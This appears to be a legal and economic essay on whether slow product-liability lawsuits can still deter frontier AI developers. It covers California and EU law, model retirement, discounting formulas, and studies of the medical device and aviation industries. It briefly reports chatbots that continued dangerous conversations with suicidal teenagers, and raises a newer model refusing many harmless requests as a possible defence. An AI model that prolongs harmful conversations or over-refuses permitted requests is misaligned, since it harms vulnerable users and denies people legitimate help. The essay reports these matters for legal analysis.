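California law favors plaintiffs more. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the state's Supreme Court allowed two ways to prove a design defect. A plaintiff can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that the design caused the injury. In the second case, the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The jury considers how grave and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, how much that design would have cost, and how much less useful it would have made the product.

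A successor model can be evidence that a safer design was possible. If GPT-5 ended a dangerous conversation that GPT-4o continued, the plaintiffs could argue that OpenAI knew how to build a chatbot that would end it. A short release cycle strengthens the argument, because a model released three months after the original probably came from research already under way, whereas a redesign five years later may depend on technology that did not exist when the maker sold the original.

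The developer can respond that it previously lacked the training method or computing power needed for the newer model, or that the newer model is safer only because it refuses many harmless requests. These are questions of fact, and experts can test some of them by giving both models the same conversations.

### Whether the jury may hear about later improvements

Evidence law limits how plaintiffs can use a product's successor as evidence. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff may not prove negligence, a product defect or the need for a warning by showing that the defendant later took steps that would have made the injury less likely. The rule exists mainly so that companies will not delay repairs for fear of helping plaintiffs. A judge may still admit the evidence for another purpose, such as showing that a precaution was feasible when the defendant disputes that it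 was.

Rule 407 applies only to steps taken after the injury. Suppose a man was harmed in December 2025 after talking to GPT-4o. GPT-5 had already been available for four months, so the rule would not stop his lawyers from showing the jury how GPT-5 handled similar conversations. Because developers release new models so often and keep old ones in service, many injuries will happen after a successor has come out, and in those cases the rule gives the developer little protection against the comparison.

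The rule would matter more if the Raines were in federal court. Adam died three days before OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and nearly four months before it released GPT-5, so the rule would cover any safety improvements in those models.

The Raines, however, sued in a California court. The state's Evidence Code also bars the use of later repairs to prove negligence, but in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) the California Supreme Court held that this bar does not apply to strict liability. The manufacturer in that case had switched its vehicle's gearbox from aluminium to malleable iron after the accident, and the court let the jury hear about the change. It reasoned that a mass producer would not leave a product unimproved, and risk countless further lawsuits, merely to keep evidence out of one case.

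That reasoning fits a frontier developer well. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and strong commercial reasons to release new models, so it would gain little by leaving a known danger in place to help its defence in San Francisco. The incentive is less clear for small changes that serve only safety, or for internal memos explaining them. A cautious lawyer might advise a company to improve the model but write less down.

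The Raines claim both negligence and strict liability, so a judge might let the jury hear about GPT-5 on one claim and instruct it to ignore GPT-5 on the other. Federal courts generally apply Rule 407 even to claims under California law, so a developer has a reason to prefer federal court when it has the choice.

### Duties that continue after release

In many states, a seller that learns of a danger after the sale may have to warn its customers. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, says a seller should do so if a reasonable person in its position would, and lists four conditions: the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk, it can identify the people who need the warning, it can reach them effectively, and the risk is serious enough to justify the burden of warning them.

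Makers of old machinery often escape this duty because they have lost track of who owns the machines. The developer of a hosted model, which runs on computers the developer controls, has an account for most users and can notify them the same day. It can also change or withdraw the model. Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after launching it, and restored it on 1 July. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but may do so sooner where safety requires it.

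The *Restatement* does not impose a general duty to recall products, but California allows a jury to find a maker negligent for failing to recall or retrofit a product when a reasonable company would have done so. A plaintiff could therefore argue that a developer who released a model carefully became negligent months later by leaving it running after complaints began to arrive. The plaintiff might also argue that every new conversation counts as a new supply of the product. Courts have not settled that question, but if they agreed, the date of release would matter much less than the date of the harm.

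A developer that has published a model's weights can no longer withdraw the model, because it can warn people but not make them delete their copies. A court would probably pay more attention to the developer's testing before release, since that was its last chance to prevent the harm.

### Keeping the retired model as evidence

A jury can compare two models only if both still exist, so preserving old models would help a court. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for the long term, and hopes eventually to make old ones available again. Its stated reasons include research, users' attachment to particular models and the possible welfare of the models themselves. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes that model as the first to go through Anthropic's full retirement process.

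A company must preserve evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Under the federal rules of procedure, if a party loses irreplaceable electronic evidence because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it, the judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. If the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence, the judge can tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable to that party, or decide the case against it. California judges can also penalise the destruction of evidence.

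The weights alone are not enough to reconstruct a conversation, because the answers also depended on hidden instructions from the developer, stored memories from earlier chats, safety filters and some randomness. OpenAI released dated versions of GPT-4o in May, August and November 2024, and a separate API label pointed to whichever version ChatGPT was using at the time. Adam may therefore have talked to several versions between September and April.

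Automatic replacement makes the problem worse for businesses that build on someone else's model. Since 1 December 2026, Google has answered requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.8 Flash. If a company's medical app gave dangerous advice in the week of the switch, its code might name Gemini 2.5 Pro even though Gemini 3.8 Flash generated the advice. Only Google's records, or careful logs kept by the app's maker, would show which model was used.

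Keeping logs conflicts with privacy, since users often want companies to delete their conversations. In a copyright case brought by *The New York Times*, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected on its users' behalf, and the obligation to keep new logs ended that September. Injury plaintiffs have an easier time when the family already has the conversations, as in the Raines' case.

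### A verdict on old software: *Benavides v. Tesla*

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury judged software long after the company had changed it. On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S drove through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, on. It hit a parked car, killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo, who was with her. The driver had taken his eyes off the road to look for his phone.

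On 1 August 2025, more than six years later, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly responsible. The jury put the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million and assigned 33% of the blame to Tesla and the rest to the driver. It added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing the total against Tesla to about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal.

Tesla had updated its cars' software many times between 2019 and the trial. In December 2023 it recalled about two million American vehicles and sent them new software with stronger checks on whether drivers were paying attention. These updates did not end the case, because the jury had to judge the car as it was in 2019. The plaintiffs' central complaints were also about decisions that a car maker can repeat in every update. They said that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and encouraged them to trust it too much.

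The trial also showed how much can depend on stored data. Tesla had said it could not find key data from the crash, but an expert for the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's computer, and the jury saw it. With a hosted AI model, plaintiffs have no equivalent of the car to examine, so if the developer has not kept the records, they may have no other source.

*Benavides* shows that updates do not defeat a claim, but it is a weaker guide to frontier models. Tesla's customers kept the same cars, so a verdict about an old version still concerned vehicles on the road. Driver assistance also poses much the same danger from year to year, whereas a frontier model's successors can bring new kinds of danger.

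### The European approach

The EU's Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, deals with changing software more directly than American law does. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or on a remote server. It excludes free and open-source software unless someone supplies it in the course of a business. It also covers medically recognised damage to psychological health, which matters for claims about chatbots.

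Under the directive, if the maker keeps control of a product after release, for instance because it can still send updates, a court considers whether the product was safe up to the time that control ended. A maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. It loses this defence if the defect came from an update under its control or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. The developer of a hosted model would nearly always have such control over it.

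Under the directive, a product is also not defective merely because a better one, or a better version of it, is already on the market or appears later. The word "merely" means a claimant could still use the successor as evidence, for example of what was technically possible. But proving a defect would take more than the fact that GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o.

Claimants in Europe have usually had much weaker rights to an opponent's documents than claimants in American courts. The directive narrows this gap by allowing a court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused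 the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that it is likely. A developer that had deleted a retired model would find it hard to rebut these presumptions.

Fast release cycles will shorten the time before this directive covers the leading models. Models on sale in Europe by 9 December 2026 will largely stay under the older rules. But if OpenAI and Anthropic keep to their recent pace, both will have new top models under the directive by about the end of February 2027. A substantial modification to an existing model can also count as a new product with its own ten-year limit for claims.

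## Whether a distant judgment can deter today

The third step of the timing objection is that judgments arrive too late to affect the conduct they judge. In theory, this is mostly right about the guidance judgments provide, but mostly wrong about the threat of damages, which a long wait weakens without removing.

### Incentives and information

Liability gives a company an incentive to take precautions if, before a release, the company compares their cost with the damages it might otherwise have to pay. In Filan's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, a legal scholar who wants stronger liability for AI developers, argued that companies that expected to be liable might try so hard to avoid harm that they never had to pay anyone.

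Liability informs companies when rulings show them what reasonable care requires, such as whether to test a model for a week or for two months, or when a chatbot should end a conversation about suicide. Courts have decided very little about frontier models so far, and their rulings may conflict. Van der Merwe and colleagues think states could differ on whether developers are liable for other people's misuse of a model, as they have differed on whether gun makers are liable for mass shootings.

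A company can estimate what a payment due in six years costs it today, but a ruling gives no guidance until it is issued. If that also takes six years, OpenAI would release nearly 30 models in the meantime at its recent pace.

### What a delayed payment is worth

Suppose a developer is considering an extra round of safety tests before a release. If it cares only about money, it will pay for the tests when they cost less than

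q × D × [(1 + i)(1 − s) / (1 + r)]^T

The symbols have these meanings:

- D is the expected damages that the tests would avoid. If they cut the chance of a $1 billion accident by ten percentage points, D is $100 million.
- q is the chance that the victims sue and win.
- T is the number of years from release to payment.
- r is the developer's discount rate, the yearly return it wants on its money. At 12%, a dollar due in a year costs it about 89 cents today.
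- i is the yearly interest that the court adds to the award.
- s is the chance each year that the developer goes out of business or that the liability itself disappears.

With D at $100 million, q at 30%, r at 12%, and i and s at zero, the developer would spend up to $30 million on the tests if it had to pay damages immediately, $21.4 million if it paid after three years, and $15.2 million if it paid after six.

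The low chance of being held liable weakens deterrence more here than the delay does. It removes 70% of the incentive, while a three-year delay removes 29% of what is left and a six-year delay removes 49%. At this discount rate, the delay would have to last 10.6 years to have as large an effect. Raising q, the chance of being held liable, from 30% to about 42% would offset a three-year delay, so helping more victims discover and prove their claims could strengthen deterrence as much as making courts much faster.

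The formula contains no term for the release cycle. A developer that must pay $100 million in 2030 for a model it releases in 2027 loses the same amount whether it has released two newer models by then or twenty. Short release cycles can still weaken deterrence, but only by changing a quantity that is in the formula, such as the cost of postponing a launch.

T includes the time before anyone sues. The tests would be worth $24.2 million in the fast lawsuit described earlier, which ended 1.9 years after release, $16.6 million in the middle one (5.2 years) and $11.8 million in the slow one (8.2 years). These figures assume that the developer pays only when the case ends. If it settles earlier, the discount is smaller.

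### Changing the assumptions

In every row of the table, D is $100 million and q is 30%, so the tests would be worth $30 million if there were no delay. Where the table gives no figure for s or i, that value is zero.

| Assumptions | Three-year delay | Six-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| r = 5% | $25.9 million | $22.4 million |
| r = 12% | $21.4 million | $15.2 million |
| r = 20% | $17.4 million | $10.0 million |
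| r = 30% | $13.7 million | $6.2 million |
| r = 12%, s = 5% | $18.3 million | $11.2 million |
| r = 12%, s = 10% | $15.6 million | $8.1 million |
| r = 12%, i = 7% | $26.2 million | $22.8 million |
| r = 12%, i = 10% | $28.4 million | $26.9 million |

A three-year delay halves the incentive only if the discount rate is about 26%, while a six-year delay halves it at about 12%.

It is hard to say which discount rate a frontier developer uses. Investors in fast-growing technology companies often want returns above 20%, and a company short of cash for computing power may value a dollar today far more than a dollar in 2030. But a company that can borrow at 7% has no good financial reason to discount a likely debt at 26%, because it could borrow the money for the precaution at the lower rate. The higher rates in the table therefore apply to a developer that cannot easily borrow or whose managers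 are impatient.

The chance that the liability disappears, s, matters about as much as the discount rate. Bankruptcy is the most obvious way this could happen, though a buyer that merges with a failing developer may take on its debts. Legislators could also remove the liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect proposals for shields modelled on Section 230, the 1996 law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. Such a law might not cover earlier injuries, but a developer that expects it to pass has less reason to fear a judgment in the 2030s.

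A pending claim can also make a company less careful. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer facing damages it could not pay might "gamble for resurrection", taking new risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. If it is going to be bankrupt anyway, a second disaster would add little to its losses. A slower case gives the developer more time to take these risks.

### Interest on the award

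If courts added interest at the developer's discount rate, delay would not affect the incentive. Prejudgment interest, which compensates a plaintiff for the wait before judgment, offsets part of the effect of delay. Inflation also offsets a little of it, because juries usually value pain and bereavement in trial-date dollars. If awards rise by 3% a year for this reason, the value of the tests with a three-year delay rises from $21.4 million to $23.3 million.

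In California, plaintiffs suing over a fatal or nonfatal injury can claim prejudgment interest of 10% a year under *Civil Code section 3291* (Public.Law). The plaintiff must first make a formal settlement offer, and the defendant must fail to accept it within 30 days or before trial, whichever comes first. The plaintiff must then win a judgment better than the offer. The California Court of Appeal explained in *Gutierrez v. State Ranch Services* (1983) that interest runs from the first offer that the judgment exceeds until the defendant pays, including during an appeal.

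Suppose a family offers to settle for $10 million, the developer refuses, the family wins $12 million, and the developer pays three years after the offer. Simple interest at 10% would add $3.6 million. The formula compounds interest, but California courts normally don't. With simple interest at 10% throughout, the value of the tests would be $27.8 million with a three-year delay and $24.3 million with a six-year delay, slightly less than in the table.

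The rule does not cover the months or years between release and the offer. If an award mixes several kinds of damages, the plaintiff has to prove which part compensates for personal injury, as Justice Mosk wrote for the California Supreme Court in *Lakin v. Watkins Associated Industries* (1993). But where the rule applies, it can reverse the usual effect of delay. A developer that can borrow at 5% loses money each year it leaves a debt unpaid at 10% interest, so it has a reason to settle a strong claim early.

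Another section of California's Civil Code lets juries add interest in tort cases even without a settlement offer. The judge first decides whether the case qualifies, and the jury then decides whether to award interest, according to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3935. Prejudgment Interest* (2016). The jury instruction, as quoted in Advocate's *The power of prejudgment “Interest as Damages”*, covers past economic loss, such as medical bills and lost wages. Such interest would add little to an award over the death of a 16-year-old, because most of the damages are likely to be for the loss of the child's love and company.

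### Multiplying the damages

Increasing the award can also restore the incentive. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that to deter harm, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages only when the defendant had a significant chance of escaping liability. The standard method sets total damages at the harm divided by the chance of liability. If victims sue and win 30% of the time, a developer that causes $100 million of harm has a 30% chance of paying $333 million, an expected payment of $100 million.

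The same reasoning extends to delay. The multiplier becomes

(1 / q) × [(1 + r) / ((1 + i)(1 − s))]^T

With a 12% discount rate, no interest, and no risk that the defendant disappears, the damages multiplier is about 4.7 for a three-year delay and 6.6 for a six-year delay. The three-year award would be $468 million, $368 million of it punitive.

The first part of this formula is open to a serious objection, because a fixed multiplier can overcorrect when a precaution also lowers the firm's chance of being held liable. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, imagines a firm with a 1% risk of a toxic leak that would do $6 million of harm. Changing its operations would reduce that harm to $5 million, which saves society an average of $10,000. If the firm has a 25% chance of being held liable either way, the change reduces its expected damages by only $2,500, and a multiplier of four corrects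 this. But if the change also makes the firm look more careful and reduces its chance of liability to 10%, its expected damages fall from $15,000 to $5,000 without a multiplier, which already matches the saving to society. A fixed multiplier of four would reduce the firm's expected damages by $40,000, and it would spend too much on precautions.

This objection does not apply to the part of the multiplier that corrects for delay. At a 12% discount rate, a three-year wait cuts the present value of the firm's expected payments by 29% whether or not it has changed its operations, so the $10,000 reward becomes about $7,100. Multiplying every award by 1.4 restores the reward. A court would need a reasonable estimate of the discount rate, but it would not need to know how each precaution affects the chance of liability.

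American courts do not set punitive damages in this way. In *Penalizing Punitive Damages*, Calandrillo (2010) criticises courts for basing awards on how reprehensible the conduct seems, and would allow punitive damages even without egregious behaviour if the defendant might have escaped liability. Weil told Filan that courts had not followed Polinsky and Shavell and should not be expected to. California requires malice, oppression or fraud for punitive damages, which rules out a multiplier for ordinary carelessness.

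Even for worse conduct, the law limits punitive damages. *Exxon Shipping v. Baker* (2008) capped them at the amount of compensatory damages in maritime cases, a limit that *Punitive Damages by Numbers* criticises as having no sound scientific basis. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional, and that one to one might be the limit where compensatory damages are already substantial. A court that applied the one-to-one limit could not add $368 million to an award of $100 million. Prejudgment interest is a more realistic remedy for delay, because it needs no proof of malice and grows with the length of the case.

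### When nobody knows the standard

The discounting model assumes that the developer can estimate its chance of being held liable. Slow courts make this harder because they take longer to settle what counts as reasonable care. In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper for the U.S. Federal Trade Commission, Calfee and Craswell (1985) show that uncertainty about the legal standard can lead a firm to take too little care or too much.

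In their model, x stands for how risky a firm's conduct is, L(x) is the expected harm, and F(x) is the chance that a court will find this much risk unlawful. L′(x) and F′(x) show how fast the harm and the chance of liability rise as the conduct becomes riskier. At the level of risk that would be best for society, the firm's incentive to take slightly more risk is

[1 − F(x)]L′(x) − F′(x)L(x)

The first term is the part of the extra harm that the firm expects to escape paying for, and it encourages too little care. The second comes from the greater chance of having to pay for any of the harm, and it encourages too much care. The firm takes too much risk if the total is positive and is too cautious if it is negative. Calfee and Craswell show that a firm may well be too cautious even if courts are equally likely to be too strict or too lenient.

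The table applies this to an invented developer choosing how long to test a model. All amounts are in millions of dollars. The last three columns show the cost of testing plus the damages the developer expects to pay, assuming that every victim sues and that the developer must pay for all the harm if the court finds its testing inadequate.

| Testing | Cost | Expected harm | Clear standard | Small doubt | Large doubt |
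|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 5 | 70 | 75 | 71.5 | 43.5 |
| Four weeks | 20 | 50 | 20 | 45 | 45 |
| Eight weeks | 40 | 45 | 40 | 42.3 | 60.3 |

Four weeks of testing is best for society, because the cost and the harm total 70, compared with 75 for one week and 85 for eight. If the developer knows that courts require four weeks, it tests for four. In the column for small doubt, its chance of liability is 95% after one week, 50% after four and 5% after eight, so it tests for eight weeks to reduce that chance. In the column for large doubt, the chances are 55%, 50% and 45%. Testing longer then makes so little difference to the outcome in court that the developer tests as little as possible.

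A three-year delay at a 12% discount rate changes only one of these choices. The developer facing small doubt cuts its testing from eight weeks to four, which is an improvement. The developer facing large doubt still tests for one week. With a clear standard, one week of testing would become the cheapest option only if the delay exceeded 13 years, because failing to meet the standard costs so much more than meeting it.

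Delay therefore weakens deterrence most by leaving developers unsure what standard courts will apply. If courts had already ruled on several similar cases, a developer could take the standard seriously even if a judgment in its own case was far off.

According to an encyclopedia entry on FindLaw, the effect of courts' errors also depends on the causation rule, which determines whether a careless injurer must pay for harm that would have happened even with proper care. If the injurer pays only for the extra harm its carelessness caused, a slight breach costs it almost nothing. The second term in Calfee and Craswell's expression then disappears, and uncertainty can only make the firm less careful. A suit over a chatbot may come close to this case if the family has to prove that a particular safeguard would have prevented the death.

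*Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) concludes that legal uncertainty also harms companies when enforcement focuses on those that stray furthest from the law. Plaintiffs' lawyers who are paid only if they win have good reason to choose cases against these companies. A developer might therefore welcome a clear standard, even a fairly demanding one.

Strict liability would reduce the need for guidance, because a developer would not have to guess what a jury will consider reasonable. The developer would still have to estimate the damages, but Weil argues that juries can be imprecise about these as long as they are not systematically biased. His argument is reasonable for a company that cares only about its average costs. It is consistent with Calfee and Craswell's result, which concerns errors about whether the defendant is liable, not how much it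 owes.

### The most optimistic developer goes first

Liability's deterrent effect also depends on the developer's own view of the danger. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare the problem to the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the companies most eager to release models may be those that most underestimate the risks.

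Suppose five developers are considering tests that cost $15 million and would avoid $100 million in expected damages. They estimate the avoided damages at $20 million, $60 million, $100 million, $140 million and $180 million. The average estimate is correct, but that does not help if the developer with the lowest estimate releases first. With a 30% chance of liability and no delay, that developer values the tests at $6 million and skips them, while the other four pay for them. With a three-year delay, the developer with the second-lowest estimate also skips the tests because it now values them at $12.8 million.

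So faster courts would help with the second developer but not with the first, which would be careless even if it had to pay on the day of the accident, mainly because it wrongly believes its model is safe. A verdict against a rival might correct that belief, so the lack of rulings matters here too. Van der Merwe and colleagues see this problem as a strong reason for safety rules that apply to every developer, whatever it thinks of its own model. Weil proposes requiring liability insurance, so that a developer also has to convince a more cautious insurer that its model is safe.

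### Managers who leave before the judgment

A company may still exist in six years, but the people who approved a release may have left. If a manager has a 15% chance of leaving each year, the chance of still being there is 61% after three years and 38% after six. A manager who ignored anything that happened after leaving would value the tests in the main example at $13.1 million with a three-year delay and $5.7 million with a six-year delay. For that manager, the delay does remove most of the incentive.

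Larger damages may not solve this. Polinsky and Shavell note that when corporations pay punitive damages, the culpable employees often escape further punishment, while shareholders and customers bear the cost. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could make officers and directors personally liable after certain catastrophes, for example if the company had not hired independent experts to investigate the risks. The Raines sued Sam Altman as well as OpenAI, but companies commonly cover such costs for their executives.

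Still, managers do not make these decisions alone, and they face some consequences early. If they own shares, expected lawsuits can lower the price they sell at, provided that buyers know about the danger. A company's lawyers also have a professional interest in cases that will continue after a particular manager leaves. Ramakrishnan argues that under a negligence rule a general counsel can tell the company's leaders that good testing and safeguards offer some protection from ruin, an argument that would be lost under strict liability.

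### When being first is worth more

Testing that postpones a launch can cost a developer much more than the testers' wages. According to complaints against OpenAI that Ramakrishnan describes, Altman moved GPT-4o's launch to 13 May 2024 to beat Google's Gemini by one day, which compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. He allegedly overruled safety staff who wanted more time.

Suppose the tests in the main example cost $5 million and would also make the developer lose its lead. If it had to pay damages immediately, it would skip the tests only if the lead was worth more than $25 million. A three-year delay lowers this threshold to $16.4 million, and a six-year delay lowers it to $10.2 million. The delay therefore changes the decision only when the lead is worth between the lowered threshold and $25 million. A developer whose lead is worth $200 million would skip the tests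 even without a delay. It would do so even if liability were also certain, because the tests would then save it only $100 million in damages.

The pace of releases affects how much a developer loses by delaying a model. A four-week delay takes up more than a third of OpenAI's median release cycle of 76 days, so the model has much less time on the market before something better replaces it. But a developer that misses one launch has another chance to overtake its rivals a few weeks later, which should make each lead less valuable. Which effect is larger depends on whether customers switch easily or stay with the first model they tried.

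### The cost of a long lawsuit

A long case delays the payment of damages, but the defendant also pays for lawyers, experts and its own employees' time every year the case lasts. Van der Merwe and colleagues count the dread of a long lawsuit in favour of slow litigation, and the discounting model can show how far that dread offsets the deterrence lost to delay.

In the main example, the tests reduce the chance of a $1 billion accident by ten percentage points. Suppose the victims of such an accident would sue 60% of the time and win half their suits, which gives the same 30% chance of liability. If the developer also spent $20 million on its defence at the end of each year, avoiding that expense would add $2.9 million to the value of the tests over three years of litigation and $4.9 million over six, for totals of $24.2 million and $20.1 million. Legal costs would thus offset about a third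 of the value lost to the longer delay.

A developer that expects to lose $500 million in court once the victims have sued can earn $60 million a year on that money, at a 12% return, until it has to pay. It gains by dragging out the case as long as a year of litigation costs less than that. Defence costs of $60 million a year would cancel the gain and restore all of the deterrence lost to delay.

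A developer facing a smaller claim has more reason to end the case quickly. With an even chance of losing $5 million, it saves only about $300,000 by putting off payment for a year, and a dispute with experts on both sides can easily cost more than that. But the plaintiff has costs too, and if a family gives up or accepts a poor settlement because it cannot face another three years in court, q or D falls and the company has less to fear from the next claim. Coordinated proceedings help plaintiffs by letting them share experts and evidence, but they also let the defendant spread its defence costs over many cases.

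## Evidence that firms respond before judgment

Companies in other industries have redesigned their products, or stopped selling them, while lawsuits were pending. OpenAI and the chatbot company Character.AI also changed their products within weeks of lawsuits over teenagers' deaths. The third step of the timing objection is therefore wrong if it means that only judgments change how firms behave. But some of these responses made nobody safer, and it is hard to tell how much the lawsuits contributed to the two AI companies' changes.

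### Share prices and research spending

A lawsuit can cost shareholders money long before a verdict. *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* (Viscusi, 2012) describes Viscusi and Joni Hersch's study of 29 product liability suits. Awards against companies lowered their share prices relative to those of similar firms, and so did newspaper reports of pending suits.

In 1993 Viscusi and Michael Moore published a comparison of large American manufacturers in the 1980s, using spending on liability insurance to measure each firm's liability costs. At the average level of these costs, liability raised the ratio of research spending to sales by 15%. The effect was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, as one would expect if firms were trying to avoid claims over defective designs. At very high liability costs, liability lowered this ratio.

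The study compared different firms rather than following each firm as its costs changed. Firms that do more research may attract more claims, and Viscusi himself now writes that the causes are difficult to sort out. More research also does not necessarily mean more safety. Viscusi's later view of product liability is mostly sceptical because he thinks courts make unpredictable awards and treat new kinds of risk more harshly than familiar ones.

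### Suppliers that stopped selling

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, studied the medical implant industry before and after a sudden rise in liability risk. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, filed for bankruptcy after widespread problems with its implants. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied Vitek's material and could afford to pay. Suppliers of silicone for breast implants faced similar suits. Suppliers of these materials then began to withdraw from the whole implant market, including products not involved in the litigation, such as heart valves.

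Galasso and Luo compared US patents for implants, excluding jaw and breast implants, with patents for other medical devices, using applications from 1985 to 1995. Implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. The decline began in 1990 and grew as more suppliers left. American firms' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which could more easily buy from suppliers abroad, so a general loss of interest in implants probably doesn't explain the decline.

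The suppliers were clearly responding to liability they expected, but they did so by leaving the market. Implants brought them little revenue, so refusing to sell was cheaper than checking which implants were safe. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that took no part in designing or making an implant, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

Galasso and Luo think the same thing could happen in AI, where a few large companies also supply many industries. A frontier developer worried about medical claims could stop serving medical apps at little cost to itself, even if the apps did patients more good than harm.

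### Safer designs that wait for the case to end

A second study covers companies that plaintiffs sued directly. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. Sixteen of them were defendants in multidistrict litigations (MDLs), with more than 215,000 cases in total. While a firm was in litigation over a type of device, its chance of applying to sell a new device of that type in a given year fell by about 40%, from 37% to roughly 22%. The drop was about half as large for firms that sold the same type of device but were not sued over it.

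The outcome in court made no clear difference to how firms responded. Firms that won had also held back new products. Defendants won about 21% of the multidistrict litigations (MDLs) and lost about 8%, while most of the rest settled or were still pending.

The devices that firms did introduce during litigation seem to have been safer. A smaller share of the problems reported with them involved injury or death, and the share was even smaller for devices introduced after the litigation ended. Galasso and Luo had no data on how often doctors used each device, so they could not calculate the risk per patient. They also found that firms filed more safety-related patents during litigation, which suggests work on safer designs had already begun.

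But many of those designs reached patients late. Litigation lasted about seven years on average, and new applications did not recover until it ended, however long that took. People in the industry told Galasso and Luo that firms worried plaintiffs would use a redesign as evidence against the original. If that worry explains the delay, slow courts can hold back safer products as well as verdicts, a harm the timing objection leaves out.

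OpenAI has not slowed down in this way. It released three models in its main line in the 15 months before the Raines sued and seven in the 15 months after. A device maker can keep selling an old design for years, but a frontier developer that delayed new models until a trial would lose customers.

### What happened when aircraft makers' liability ended

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended most product liability claims against the makers of small American aircraft once a plane was 18 years old. About 65% of the planes in use were already that old when the law took effect. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) used the law to test how liability affects accidents. The study drew a sample of 20,000 aircraft from records of more than 210,000 between 1982 and 2003. Half of the sample had been in an accident, and the study weighted its results to correct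 for oversampling accidents.

A plane became less likely to have an accident once its maker's liability ended. Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013) reports a final estimate of about a 13.6% reduction. Owners flew these planes less, especially at night, and pilots were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. Helland and Tabarrok conclude that people take more care when they cannot count on compensation.

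The result leaves open whether liability makes manufacturers careful. The makers had designed these planes at least 18 years earlier and could do little to change them, which allowed Helland and Tabarrok to isolate the behaviour of owners and pilots. The finding may apply to a business that builds on an AI model, since it can test the model and limit what it does. It is much less relevant to a suicidal teenager, who is in no position to take extra precautions.

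Helland and Tabarrok report that the manufacturers Cessna and Beech stopped making small planes because of liability and resumed soon after the law passed. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, blame the earlier rise in liability costs for a 90% fall in sales of new planes. Pilots kept flying old planes, and Nelson and Drews estimate that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000.

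### Does liability add anything to markets and regulation?

Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* that a company's liability to its customers probably adds little safety when its product sells widely. Customers already buy less of a product they think is dangerous. Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% after seven people died from contaminated capsules in 1982, and Audi's sales dropped by 69% after reports that its cars accelerated without warning. Regulators also pay most attention to products that many people use. If these pressures have led a company to take a precaution, the threat of lawsuits mainly adds legal costs.

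Skeptics of liability's effect on safety draw largely on evidence from the 1970s and 1980s, when claims rose steeply. Small-aircraft makers' liability costs grew about ninefold, but the fatal accident rate, which was already falling, fell more slowly than before. Lawsuits over the vaccine for diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from an average of two a year to 217, but the vaccine stayed the same. John Graham found no detectable effect of liability on American road deaths between 1950 and 1988. He also examined five safety problems in motor vehicles, including the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, and concluded that liability was never necessary for the improvements but sometimes brought them about sooner.

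Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) reply that these studies examine the effect of moving from negligence to stricter liability, and that none of them tests how safe products would be if injured customers could not sue at all. Aircraft and vaccines are also unusual products, because a plane that tends to crash is useless as well as dangerous, and vaccine makers have few alternative designs. Goldberg and Zipursky cite George Eads and Peter Reuter's 1983 interviews with executives of large firms, which found that liability influenced design more than regulation or reputation did. But the interviews also found that liability often gave firms no clear idea of what to change.

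Their strongest argument is that the three pressures depend on one another. A lawsuit can uncover facts that journalists report and regulators then act on, so markets and regulators might put less pressure on firms if the lawsuits stopped. Polinsky and Shavell accept that litigation can have this effect, but doubt that its total benefit is worth the cost for most widely sold products.

Even on Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning, liability can add more to safety in frontier AI than in aircraft or vaccines. Market pressure on OpenAI partly worked against safety, since some paying users demanded the return of GPT-4o, which the Raines call defective. American law requires clinical trials for new drugs but not for general-purpose chatbots. Polinsky and Shavell also think the case for liability is stronger when a company injures people who are not its customers, which would include the victims of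 a cyberattack carried out with a model's help.

### Changes at Character.AI and OpenAI

Character.AI lets people talk to AI-generated characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued it over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of the characters. The table lists the main safety changes that Character.AI made after her suit and that OpenAI made after the Raines sued it.

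| Suit | Company's action | Date | Days after suit |
|---|---|---|---|
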